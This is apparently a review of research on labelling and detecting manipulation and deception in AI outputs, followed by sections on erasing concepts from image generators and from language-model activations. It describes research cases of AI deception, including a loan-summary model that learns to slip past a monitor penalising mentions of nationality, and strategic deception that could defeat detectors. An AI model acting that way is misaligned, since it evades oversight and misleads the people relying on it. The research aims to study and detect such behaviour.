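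Extreme examples also tend to differ in several ways at once. Reply 8 contains lies, guilt and a false deadline, and reply 1 contains none of them, so the direction may blend all three. Reply 6 is clearly deceptive but applies no pressure, so it could end up in the middle of the scale.

Many researchers use instructions to produce extreme examples. In Shen and colleagues' study, this created two clearly separate groups of conversations. Annotators rated how strongly each conversation pursued a hidden aim on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.54 for conversations with such an aim and 1.42 for the others. Developers who test a detector only on such data will rarely see how it handles cases in between. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. The researchers told a chatbot to use manipulation tactics, to persuade a simulated user, or simply to be helpful,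 and the persuasion condition should supply some intermediate cases.

Merrill and Srivastava obtain their pairs without telling the model to deceive. They sample several responses to the same situation and keep one honest and one deceptive response. The car and the buyer are the same in both, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the topic. To find the point at which the model commits to deceiving, they cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence, sample 50 continuations and count how many end in deception. If 30 do, the deception rate at that sentence is 0.6. This rate is the share of continuations classified as deceptive under the rule. It resembles a membership degree but doesn't measure how deceptive any one response is.

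### Annotators and majority votes

Annotated texts can include borderline cases, unless researchers filter them out beforehand. Manipulative language is fairly rare in film scripts, so Wang and colleagues searched for 175 key phrases common in manipulative conversations and trained a classifier to find further candidates. Dialogue in which a character manipulates by withholding information is unlikely to match a key phrase.

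Three students then judged each dialogue. They could answer "cannot decide" when naming the technique or the victim's vulnerability, but they had to answer yes or no on whether the dialogue contained manipulation at all. All three gave the same yes-or-no answer for 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues. They split two to one on the other 1,085, about 27%.

Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Fleiss' kappa:

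κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Here *P*ₒ is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if everyone answered at random but said yes as often as the annotators did overall. The counts in MentalManip imply that *P*ₒ is about 0.82 and *P*ₑ about 0.55, which gives a κ of about 0.60, close to the 0.596 that Wang and colleagues report.

Agreement was lower in MultiManip, a later dataset of 220 conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, had five students label the conversations, and κ was 0.429. The students found shaming and anger fairly easy to label but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Missing information may explain part of the difficulty, since nobody can identify feigned innocence without knowing whether the contestant is innocent.

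| Source | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Does this film dialogue contain manipulation? | κ = 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Does this reality-show dialogue contain manipulation? | κ = 0.429 |
| Shen and colleagues | Which tactic does this chatbot message use? | α = 0.47 |
| Shen and colleagues | How manipulative is this conversation, from 1 to 5? | α = 0.61 |
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Does this reply to a goodbye contain a listed tactic? | α = 0.91 to 1 |

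The rows aren't strictly comparable because they differ in the statistic, the number of options and the share of manipulative texts. But agreement is only moderate wherever people judge manipulation itself.

For deception, Merrill and Srivastava asked crowd workers to mark the sentence at which a model's decision became clear. When workers chose a sentence, the majority choice matched the automatically detected sentence in 96.8% of cases. However, in 34.2% of all responses, workers said no decision was clear yet. They were unsure what the model was going to do, not what "deception" means.

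Majority voting hides how close a vote was. Suppose 55% of all competent judges would call reply 4 manipulative. If *p* is that share and a researcher picks three judges at random, the majority says yes with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.57.

The label is therefore close to a coin toss. In about 26% of such draws, all three judges agree, and reply 4 looks like a clear case in the dataset. With a thousand judges, the majority would almost always say yes, which would make the label more stable but leave the case just as borderline.

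Wang and colleagues released two versions of their labels. One uses the majority vote for all 4,000 dialogues, so a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. The other keeps only the 2,915 unanimous dialogues. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* likewise analysed only the replies on which both raters agreed. Leaving out disputed cases removes careless mistakes, but it also removes borderline cases, so a developer who tests a detector on the rest learns little about how it behaves near the threshold. Keeping the vote shares would preserve the disagreement and allow training on soft labels such as 0.67. However, a vote share isn't necessarily a membership degree, since one of the three students may have misread the dialogue.

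### Scores from a judge

People can't read every conversation in a large benchmark, so researchers often use a language model as a judge. Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o score 13,000 conversations between 13 models and a simulated user. It rated the intensity of each of the fifteen strategies from 0 to 10, and the researchers added up the ratings. Four models averaged more than 30 points. A total of 30 could come from three blatant strategies rated 10 each or from ten faint ones rated 3 each.

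Some of the points may not reflect manipulation. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for fostering dependency fell, but those for obfuscation, tactical deception and two other strategies rose. The researchers suggest that the model may just have expressed itself more cautiously, in which case the judge counted hedging as manipulation.

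A single score can also mix up membership degree, intensity and confidence. Suppose a judge gives 60 out of 100 to each of these:

- Reply 4, with its half-sentence about the battery. The judge has all the facts, and the case is borderline.
- "I'd be a little sad if you left without it." This is clearly a guilt trip, but a mild one.
- "The price doubles at midnight." The judge doesn't know whether this is true.

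Checking the price list would move the score for the midnight claim close to 0 or 100, but no check would settle reply 4. For the guilt trip, the only question is whether something so mild is worth suppressing. A developer who sees three scores of 60 can't tell these situations apart. Wang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking their annotators to rate their confidence separately.

Language-model judges also use rating scales differently from people. In Shen and colleagues' study, a judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57 but were much lower. For conversations with a hidden aim, the annotators gave an average rating of 4.54 for pursuing that aim, while the judge gave 2.17. With a threshold of 3, the average such conversation would count as pursuing a hidden aim by the human ratings but not by the judge's.

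Judges make mistakes on clear cases too. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three students had considered free of manipulation. The researchers noticed that it tended to mistake general nastiness, such as swearing, for manipulation. When a judge disagrees with a group of people, the case may be borderline, or the judge may be wrong.

### Ambiguity collapse

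Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a more general danger called ambiguity collapse, in which a language model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it. They count vague terms as ambiguous. In 2023, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", to comply with a new law. The Bible is a borderline case, but someone who receives only a yes or a no doesn't learn that.

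People and institutions also settle unclear terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. Models are cheap and always available, so one model's interpretation can spread very widely. Users often treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they might take a friend's answer as a starting point for discussion. And a model's verdict usually comes with no procedure like a court's, which requires reasons and allows appeals. More detailed instructions for the model acting as judge can remove an ambiguity, but they still leave borderline cases. Once researchers use the verdicts as correct labels in a dataset, that model's interpretation can become the standard for later models.

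Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main evidence about AI training comes from a study by He and colleagues, in which several judge models applied rules from Anthropic's constitution to the same scenarios. The models' verdicts on what counted as "humanity's benefit" differed in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule leaves room for several defensible moral positions. That is plausible for such a broad phrase, but the models may also have made mistakes, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the film dialogues. We would need to know how people divide on the same scenarios to find out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that full agreement might be even more worrying, because it would create the illusion of a single correct reading. But if both agreement and disagreement can be signs of collapse, the verdicts alone can't test the theory.

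Both a human majority vote and a single model's verdict can hide the fact that a case was contested, but with human votes, researchers can recover the disagreement if they kept the individual votes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that partly fixes this for models by applying several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and referring the case to people if the verdicts differ. Yue and colleagues did the opposite, setting their judge model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 0.1 to make its scores nearly deterministic.

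Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often the harms occur. They accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. Their argument is more persuasive for training labels than for answers to users. A parent who asks whether a film is appropriate for a child can ask a follow-up question, but a developer who downloads a finished dataset may never learn which labels were contested.

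### Deception and the model's beliefs

Whether a reply is deceptive depends partly on what the speaker believes and is trying to achieve, which may not be clear from a transcript. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers therefore lack the examples they need to test detectors of strategic deception. They treat a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour.

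Their first problem is that deception has levels, which they adapt from a scheme for animal behaviour:

- Passive deception: a stick insect looks like a twig, and it can't stop doing so.
- Conditioned deception: an opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door without needing the toilet, because whining has got it into the garden before. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably belongs here too.
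- Complex deception: a poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe her and fold.

Smith and colleagues want detectors for complex deception. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, but a model that deceives strategically might also try to defeat the measurement. To tell whether deception is habitual or strategic, researchers can vary what the deceived person believes and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, if a dog keeps up a misleading whine when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

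This is harder with AI models. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. The model may have been hiding something, or it may have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities without representing why.

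The second problem is role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

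They asked several Google models whether the models would be likely to encounter MASK's system prompts, the background instructions for each scenario, in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. Because a yes-or-no question may itself suggest a test, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person behind each prompt. It often guessed an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK, but rarely for the control set. They acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until asked. The results therefore show that Gemini can recognise the scenarios as artificial, but not that it treated them as fiction when it answered.

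A model can also give a wrong answer without trying to deceive. In an early version of another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. A wrong letter looks like a lie told to prevent harm. But Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably combining a refusal with the instruction to reply with one letter. They also consider that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to suppress the explanation.

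The third problem is that prompts can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and count a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under normal questioning, and stopped only when given strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. With MASK's characters, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it stop. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been a sincere mistake rather than a lie.

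Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each of them useful but insufficient:

1. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, without asking about its intentions. They would still need to know what it believes, and would have to decide whether a line in a story counts as false. Such a detector would also miss a misleading truth like reply 6, unless a follow-up question drew out a lie.
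2. They could use the model's written reasoning. If it states a plan to deceive, the label is usually clear. But deception that the model doesn't write down would count as honest, and a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving would get a perfect score. Future models may also reason in code or without words.
3. They could train a model to hold a particular belief and then to lie about it. The training may produce only a reflex, and implanting beliefs doesn't always work, especially implausible ones. If the model also learns to hide the belief, it becomes hard to check that the belief is there. One option is to choose beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.
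4. They could study models that carry out tasks, because actions can contradict words. But natural settings offer many alternative explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 didn't deceive strategically in them at all.
5. They could train detectors on simple deception and hope that they also work on complex deception. This might succeed, but nobody could confirm it without reliable examples of complex deception.

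Nobody tells the models to deceive in Merrill and Srivastava's situations, which avoids one of these difficulties. But the situations don't establish what the models believe or intend. A card player who announces the wrong rank, for instance, may be treating bluffing as part of the game.

### Vague cases and unknown facts

More evidence would resolve some of these doubts. Researchers may not know whether the loan model has a fixed habit or adapts to what the monitor notices, but they could change the monitor and see what happens. Suppose they find that the model mostly writes harsh summaries out of habit but sometimes adjusts its wording when the monitor becomes stricter. They could still disagree about whether this is complex deception, and only then would the case be borderline, because they would already know how the model behaves.

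Role-play makes the label "deceptive" ambiguous. Even if researchers could prove that Gemini regarded the President as fictional, the label could refer to the agent's lie to the President or to an attempt to mislead the real user. Researchers building a dataset can settle this by choosing one meaning and stating it.

Sometimes there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a man who says he left his keycard at home but may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A model's beliefs may be even less definite, because they change so easily with the prompt. They are also harder to infer than an animal's. Observers can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because they can assume that it wants food, safety or a mate. With a language model, they have to guess both what it believes and what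 it wants.

These difficulties matter most for strategic deception. They matter less to a retailer that wants its assistant to stop leaving out a product's battery life, because the retailer doesn't need to know whether the assistant planned the omission or learned it from advertising copy. The customer gets the same false impression either way, and an annotator with the product sheet can see that the fact is missing.

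## Erasing objects, styles and nudity from image generators

Researchers can remove bicycles, Van Gogh's style and nudity from the same image generator with the same method and then compare the results. Labelling images is also easier than labelling deception, because people can see whether a picture contains a bicycle without working out what the generator believes. The experiments only partly support the idea that objects are easier than styles to erase without side effects, which one would expect if objects were clearly defined and styles weren't.

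### The erasure objective

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model from 2022. It starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. At each step, a neural network estimates which part of the current image is noise. The estimate depends on the prompt, so the same starting noise can produce a picture of a spaniel or a church.

To erase a concept, developers usually retrain the network to treat the concept's name as if it were a different prompt. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the common objective. In slightly simplified notation, it is to minimise

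‖ε′(*c*ₑ) − ε(*c*ₜ)‖² + λ ‖ε′(*c*ₙ) − ε(*c*ₙ)‖².

- ε(*c*) is the original network's noise estimate for the prompt *c*, and ε′(*c*) is the retrained network's estimate.
- *c*ₑ is the concept to erase, such as "Van Gogh".
- *c*ₜ is the replacement concept, such as "a painting" or an empty prompt.
- *c*ₙ is a concept that the developer wants to preserve.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two estimates.
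- λ sets how much preservation counts relative to erasure.

The first term is zero when the retrained network's output for "Van Gogh" exactly matches the original's output for "a painting". The second is zero when the output for the preserved concept is unchanged. According to *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small λ usually reduces image quality, while a large λ usually leaves the erasure incomplete.

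The formula doesn't represent the degree to which something belongs to a concept. The developer names some concepts to erase and some to preserve, and doesn't specify what should happen to anything in between. If the target is Van Gogh, the effect on other landscapes with thick brushwork depends on how similar the network's vectors for their prompts are to those for the Van Gogh prompt.

Some methods calculate the new weights directly, and their formulas show where the damage falls. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies a prompt's vector by a matrix *W*₀. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, look for the smallest change to this matrix that makes the erased concept *x* produce exactly what its replacement *y* used to produce. For a single concept, their method, ErasePro, gives

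*W* = *W*₀ + *W*₀(*y* − *x*)*x*ᵀ / (*x*ᵀ*x*).

The output for any other prompt vector *u* is then

*Wu* = *W*₀*u* + *k* *W*₀(*y* − *x*), where *k* = (*x* · *u*) / (*x* · *x*).

For the erased concept itself, *k* is 1 and the replacement is complete. If *u* is at right angles to *x*, *k* is 0 and nothing changes. A close neighbour might have a *k* of 0.8, so its output would shift 80% as much as the target's. The damage also grows with the distance between *x* and its replacement *y*. This is only a rough guide, because a real generator has many layers with non-linear steps between them.

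Older methods of this type trade off matching the replacement output exactly against keeping changes to the weights small, so they only partly replace the old output. If *x* has length 1, the version that Chen and colleagues criticise leaves the output exactly halfway between the old one and the replacement. They think erased concepts reappear when prompts are complicated because part of the old output remains.

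### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Bui and colleagues measured the damage from erasing a concept, using 25 concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. After erasing one concept, they generated 500 images for each of the 25 and checked how often an image classifier had the requested concept among its five best guesses. They counted the drop in that share as the damage.

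When the researchers replaced "English springer" with an empty prompt, the classifier no longer found a springer in any image. Scores for other dog breeds also dropped sharply, while most vehicles and instruments hardly changed. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes, the small structures that hold church bells, which got worse whatever the researchers erased. Even the unedited model produced these successfully only about 60% of the time. Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first.

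Erasing Van Gogh, Taylor Swift, guns or nudity did little harm to the 25 concepts tested. But all 25 are objects, so the test didn't measure the effect on the styles closest to Van Gogh's.

Bui and colleagues then erased one concept per group with seven replacements. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least, because "waste collection vehicle" produces much the same pictures as "garbage truck". An unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best replacement was a closely related concept that isn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck.

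Their method searches for such a replacement automatically. In a test with ten objects, they erased five and kept five. The classifier still found the kept objects in 95.6% of images, compared with 97.6% before erasure. Another method, UCE (Unified Concept Editing), erased the targets slightly more thoroughly, but the classifier then found the kept objects in only 49.5% of images.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found a similar pattern with six methods and 79 everyday objects. Erasing a concept did more damage to concepts closer to it. They also found under-suppression. After they erased "vehicle", the models could still draw cars, and in six categories the narrower concepts survived the erasure more than 80% of the time. Erasing "car" could also leave "red car" intact. A red car is clearly a car, so vagueness can't explain these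 errors.

A model's representations of objects can overlap even when people easily tell the objects apart. Wei, Li and colleagues erased five objects one at a time. Detections fell by 97% for parachutes but by only 56% for cassette players. They plausibly attribute the smaller drop to overlap between the model's representations of cassette players and other electronic devices, though they also call "cassette player" an abstract concept, which is an odd description of a physical object.

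### Objects, styles and unsafe content compared

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) compared five erasure methods on 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and 7 categories of unsafe content, including violence and self-harm. They prompted the models with each concept's name and with descriptions that avoid the name. For example, one description of a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. They also checked whether the models could still produce other concepts, some chosen at random and some similar to the erased one.

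The table gives their results for the unedited model and for two methods, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) and MACE, which can erase many concepts at once. All figures are percentages of images, as judged by classifiers. For unsafe content, the random concepts are everyday objects and the similar ones are harmless things that resemble it.

| Erased concept | Model | Target appears when named | Target appears when described at length | Random concepts kept | Similar concepts kept |
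|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Unedited | 94.3 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| | ESD | 10.3 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| | MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| Art styles | Unedited | 67.8 | 10.9 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| | ESD | 1.7 | 4.5 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| | MACE | 3.6 | 6.9 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| Unsafe content | Unedited | 52.9 | 39.4 | 95.1 | 63.1 |
| | ESD | 19.5 | 29.3 | 92.2 | 48.0 |
| | MACE | 18.6 | 34.5 | 95.3 | 57.0 |

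When the prompt named the target, both methods removed styles about as well as objects. Unsafe content was much harder to remove, and both methods left more than a third of what the unedited model produced. Long descriptions brought back much of the erased content. With these prompts, the edited models still produced 38 to 50% of the objects that the unedited model did, 41 to 63% of the styles and 74 to 88% of the unsafe content.

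The figures for described styles are hard to interpret because even the unedited model rarely produced the right style from a description. Ambiguous descriptions may be part of the reason. According to the supplement to *EMMA*, four English speakers matched descriptions to one of five concepts, and they were right every time for objects but only 80% of the time for styles. Sunflowers, cypresses and thick brushstrokes suggest Van Gogh, but other painters used them too, so a model that paints like one of those painters hasn't necessarily forgotten Van Gogh.

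ESD caused more collateral damage when it erased styles than when it erased objects. Erasing one style more than halved the model's success with other styles, even randomly chosen ones, whereas erasing an object mainly hurt similar objects. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a version of ESD erased 100 artists. Its pictures then matched 100 artists it was supposed to keep no better than the erased ones, scoring 19.55 and 19.66 on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Styles may suffer more because painters have more in common with each other than unrelated objects do. But MACE kept most other styles, so the damage depends a good deal on the method.

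The classifiers add their own errors. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia compared the object classifier's labels with human labels for the same images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The classifier scored 0.97 on images from the unedited model but averaged 0.68 on images from three edited ones. Two other classifiers did even worse on the edited models. Erasure often leaves distorted or half-recognisable objects, which are harder to label.

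Unsafe content may be the hardest to erase because it varies in kind as well as degree. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, point out that violence includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and that two existing methods mainly removed the bloodshed. They generate pairs of images with and without the target concept, then cluster the differences within each pair. The centre of each cluster serves as a prototype, and during generation the model moves away from the prototype that best matches the prompt.

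Cai and colleagues used 16 prototypes for unsafe content, two for a cartoon character such as Snoopy and one for an artist's style. A style can therefore be a matter of degree and still have a single typical form. However, they chose these numbers themselves and reported tests of different numbers only for sexual and shocking content. On prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, their method reduced the share of images that a detector flagged from 35.6% to 5.2%. The method also has a sharp cut-off, since it does nothing if no prototype is similar enough to the prompt.

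### Why styles were easier to erase in an earlier benchmark

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) had already cast doubt on the idea that objects are easier to erase than styles, because seven of the nine methods it tested did better on styles. The team turned photographs of 20 kinds of object into pictures in 60 styles and trained Stable Diffusion on them. They then erased one style or object at a time and counted how often a classifier no longer recognised it. The table shows the results for four of the nine methods, with the share of other styles and objects that survived.

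| Method | Erased target | Target no longer recognised | Others of the same type kept | Others of the other type kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | Style | 88.48% | 56.77% | 46.60% |
| | Object | 45.64% | 90.63% | 73.46% |
| ESD | Style | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
| | Object | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% |
| SalUn | Style | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| | Object | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% |
| SPM | Style | 60.94% | 92.39% | 84.33% |
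| | Object | 71.25% | 90.79% | 81.65% |

The largest gap in the table is for FMN (Forget-Me-Not), which reduces the network's attention to the erased word. But its high score for styles came with a lot of damage. After FMN erased a style, the model produced fewer than half of the requested objects correctly, although none of them were meant to be erased. A badly damaged model rarely produces the target, so it scores well for erasure. ESD is better evidence against the simple expectation, because it erased styles more thoroughly than objects and with less damage. SPM erased objects more thoroughly than styles, with similar damage in both cases.

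The styles in this benchmark were also unusually easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues created them with an online photo editor that applied each style consistently, and their classifier recognised 98% of the styles in images from the trained generator. With WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, it recognised only 56.7%. Unlike a photo editor's presets, real painters change over the years, borrow from others and have imitators. The benchmark therefore compared objects with fairly well-defined styles.

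The classifier may also favour styles because a slight change in colours or brushstrokes can stop a picture from counting as a particular style, while a dog with strange colours still counts as a dog. The number of options has a small effect too. A classifier guessing at random would miss the erased style 98.3% of the time with 60 styles, and the erased object 95% of the time with 20 objects. That difference of 3.3 percentage points can't account for FMN's gap of 43.

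Object erasure sometimes scores poorly because of how the classifier labels the resulting images. ESD tended to turn erased objects into vague shapes like waves and trees, which the classifier labelled "sea" or "trees". ESD therefore scored poorly when the object to erase was the sea.

Chen and colleagues erased the styles of four real artists, including Monet and Salvador Dalí, and six other concepts, such as "man" and the cartoon fish Nemo. UCE removed the styles completely according to CLIP, but 14.8% of the images for the other concepts still showed the target. This doesn't settle the question, because they replaced every artist with the word "artist", which is close in meaning, but replaced "man" with "dog".

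Researchers still haven't agreed on how to score styles. Bui and colleagues used CLIP because they knew of no reliable style detector and considered human judges expensive and easily biased. *HyperErase* (2026) uses a trained style classifier, while *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) uses CLIP, although both score objects with the same standard classifier. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) relies partly on GPT-5 to name the artist. A CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text, on a continuous scale with no natural cutoff for when a picture stops being a Van Gogh. Object and style scores therefore often measure different things.

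### Nudity, detector thresholds and image quality

There is no sharp line between nudity and acceptable content such as swimwear, marble statues and medical drawings, so developers have to decide how much of this content to lose. Researchers usually test erasure with NudeNet, a detector that finds exposed body parts and gives each one a confidence score. They often take their test prompts from I2P, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, even though many of the prompts mention nothing explicit.

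Chen and colleagues built a weaker and a stronger version of ErasePro for this purpose. They measured image quality with FID, which compares a large set of generated images with real ones. Lower values are better.

| Model | Exposed parts found | Female breasts | Feet, armpits and bellies | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1,234 | 391 | 661 | 26.06 |
| ErasePro, weaker | 224 | 59 | 124 | 27.33 |
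| ErasePro, stronger | 180 | 33 | 108 | 29.64 |

The weaker version removed most of the exposed parts with a small loss of quality. The stronger one removed another 44 but raised FID almost three times as much. The total mixes clear cases of nudity with parts that most people wouldn't count as nudity. Feet, armpits and bellies made up more than half of the parts found in the unedited model's images, and removing feet would be a defect in images for a shoe shop.

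Wei, Li and colleagues found a steeper trade-off when they varied how much of the network their method could change. The unedited model had 560 detections and an FID of 32.57. Their lenient setting left 178 detections with an FID of 31.26, and their strict setting left 54 with an FID of 40.28. They chose a compromise with 116 detections and an FID of 34.87.

Both studies tested the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts from I2P, but one reports 1,234 exposed parts and the other 560. Wei, Li and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7, and the choice of threshold can change the results a lot. When Bui and colleagues scored the same images at several thresholds, the share of one method's images with any exposed part fell from 13.84% at a threshold of 0.3 to 1.68% at 0.8.

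The threshold can also change which method looks best. At 0.5, ESD left fewer flagged images than UCE (2.36% against 3.42%), but at 0.7 it left slightly more (0.74% against 0.68%). Bui and colleagues' method had the lowest rate from 0.5 upwards, but a competitor did better at 0.3. The detector's confidence also doesn't measure how fully an image counts as nudity or how explicit it is, since a clearly naked person in a dark corner may score 0.4 and a bare foot in good light may score 0.9.

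Some nudity remains after erasure because it isn't tied to particular words. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* that the word "birth" could produce images of exposed bodies. When they used more and more words to describe the nudity ESD should erase, erasure soon stopped improving while the quality of other images got worse. They had more success when they also gave the method pictures of what to remove.

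### What carries over to language models

Erasing a concept from a language model would probably damage neighbouring concepts too. The vectors for manipulation and ordinary persuasion, for example, are likely to overlap, so erasing manipulation from the retailer's assistant might make it worse at vivid appeals like reply 3 as well as lies like reply 8. Bui and colleagues' results suggest replacing manipulative answers with a close relative, such as the balanced recommendation in reply 2, rather than a refusal, which is more like their empty prompt. They tested only images, so this is a guess.

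Zhang and colleagues tried to erase combinations such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping other dogs and other pictures in that style. The erasure method ESD removed 91.42% of the combinations, but it preserved only 4.88% of the pictures with the same style and a different object, and 14.72% of those with the same object in a different style. Narrow targets are likely to be difficult in language too, for example when a developer wants to remove flattery from sales advice but keep it in wedding speeches.

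Tests that use the concept's name are even less informative about language models. Users who want a Van Gogh usually write "Van Gogh", but an assistant may manipulate a customer who only asked about a vacuum cleaner. Erasure was often much less complete on the indirect prompts in EMMA and I2P, which are closer to this situation. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes erasure that disrupts how a prompt guides the model towards a concept from erasure that makes the model less likely to produce the concept at all. Only the second kind would help much against manipulation that nobody asked for.

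Other parts of the image work don't apply to deception. A picture contains nearly everything needed to judge whether it shows nudity, but a transcript often isn't enough to judge whether an answer is deceptive.

A language model also needs the concept of deception for other tasks, such as warning a user about a fraudulent email or helping a novelist write a con man. Fully erasing the concept would remove these abilities too, whereas erasing Van Gogh's style from an image generator removes its ability to imitate him, which is the goal.

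Many image methods edit the layers where the encoded prompt enters the image network. A language model has no separate text encoder, because the same network processes the prompt and generates the answer. Researchers trying to erase a concept from a language model therefore often work on its activations.

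## Erasing a concept from a language model's activations

The simplest way to erase a concept from a model's activations is to remove one direction. Let *h* be the activations for a word and *v* the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Removal subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*, whose size is the score *h* · *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.

If *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), then *h*′ = (0, 4). The edit is larger for inputs with higher scores, but every input ends up with a score of zero, including both the vivid appeal in reply 3 and the lies in reply 8.

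Removing a direction from a model's activations sets every reply's score along it to zero, but honest replies may not normally score zero. If honest replies average 1 and manipulative ones 5, removal changes both groups and gives them a value typical of neither. *Centered Ablation* (2026) traces some common failures to this kind of offset. At a model's last layer, removing a direction is the same as adding a fixed pattern to the scores of all possible next words, scaled by how closely the activations line up with the direction. If the direction overlaps with what the activations for all text have in common, the edit also affects ordinary text. It rewrites harmless answers and, when it is strong enough, turns the output into nonsense. The overlap also dilutes the part of the direction that distinguishes the two groups, so the edit is too weak on its targets. The paper proposes taking the shared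 component out of the direction first.

Removing one direction also leaves most of the information in place. Jiang (2026) gives a simple example in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. Jiang tested this on small models trained for tasks such as counting nested brackets. After removing one direction, Jiang trained a new probe, which came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

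Iterative nullspace projection repeats the procedure until no linear probe beats chance. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models that argued for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. Removing so many directions is likely to damage a model's other abilities.

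### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed how to do the job in one step. Their method makes the covariance between every activation and the label zero. For a label *Z* that is 1 for manipulative examples and 0 for the rest, the covariance with the activation *X*ᵢ is

Cov(*X*ᵢ, *Z*) = P(*Z* = 1) · (E[*X*ᵢ | *Z* = 1] − E[*X*ᵢ]),

where E stands for an average. This is zero for every activation exactly when manipulative and other examples have the same average activations.

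A linear classifier computes *b* + *w* · *x*, so its average output for a group is its output at the group's average activations. If the two groups have the same average activations, they get the same average output. Training normally minimises a convex loss, and replacing a group's outputs with their average never raises the expected value of such a loss. The classifier would therefore do at least as well if it ignored its input and gave every example that shared average. So no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

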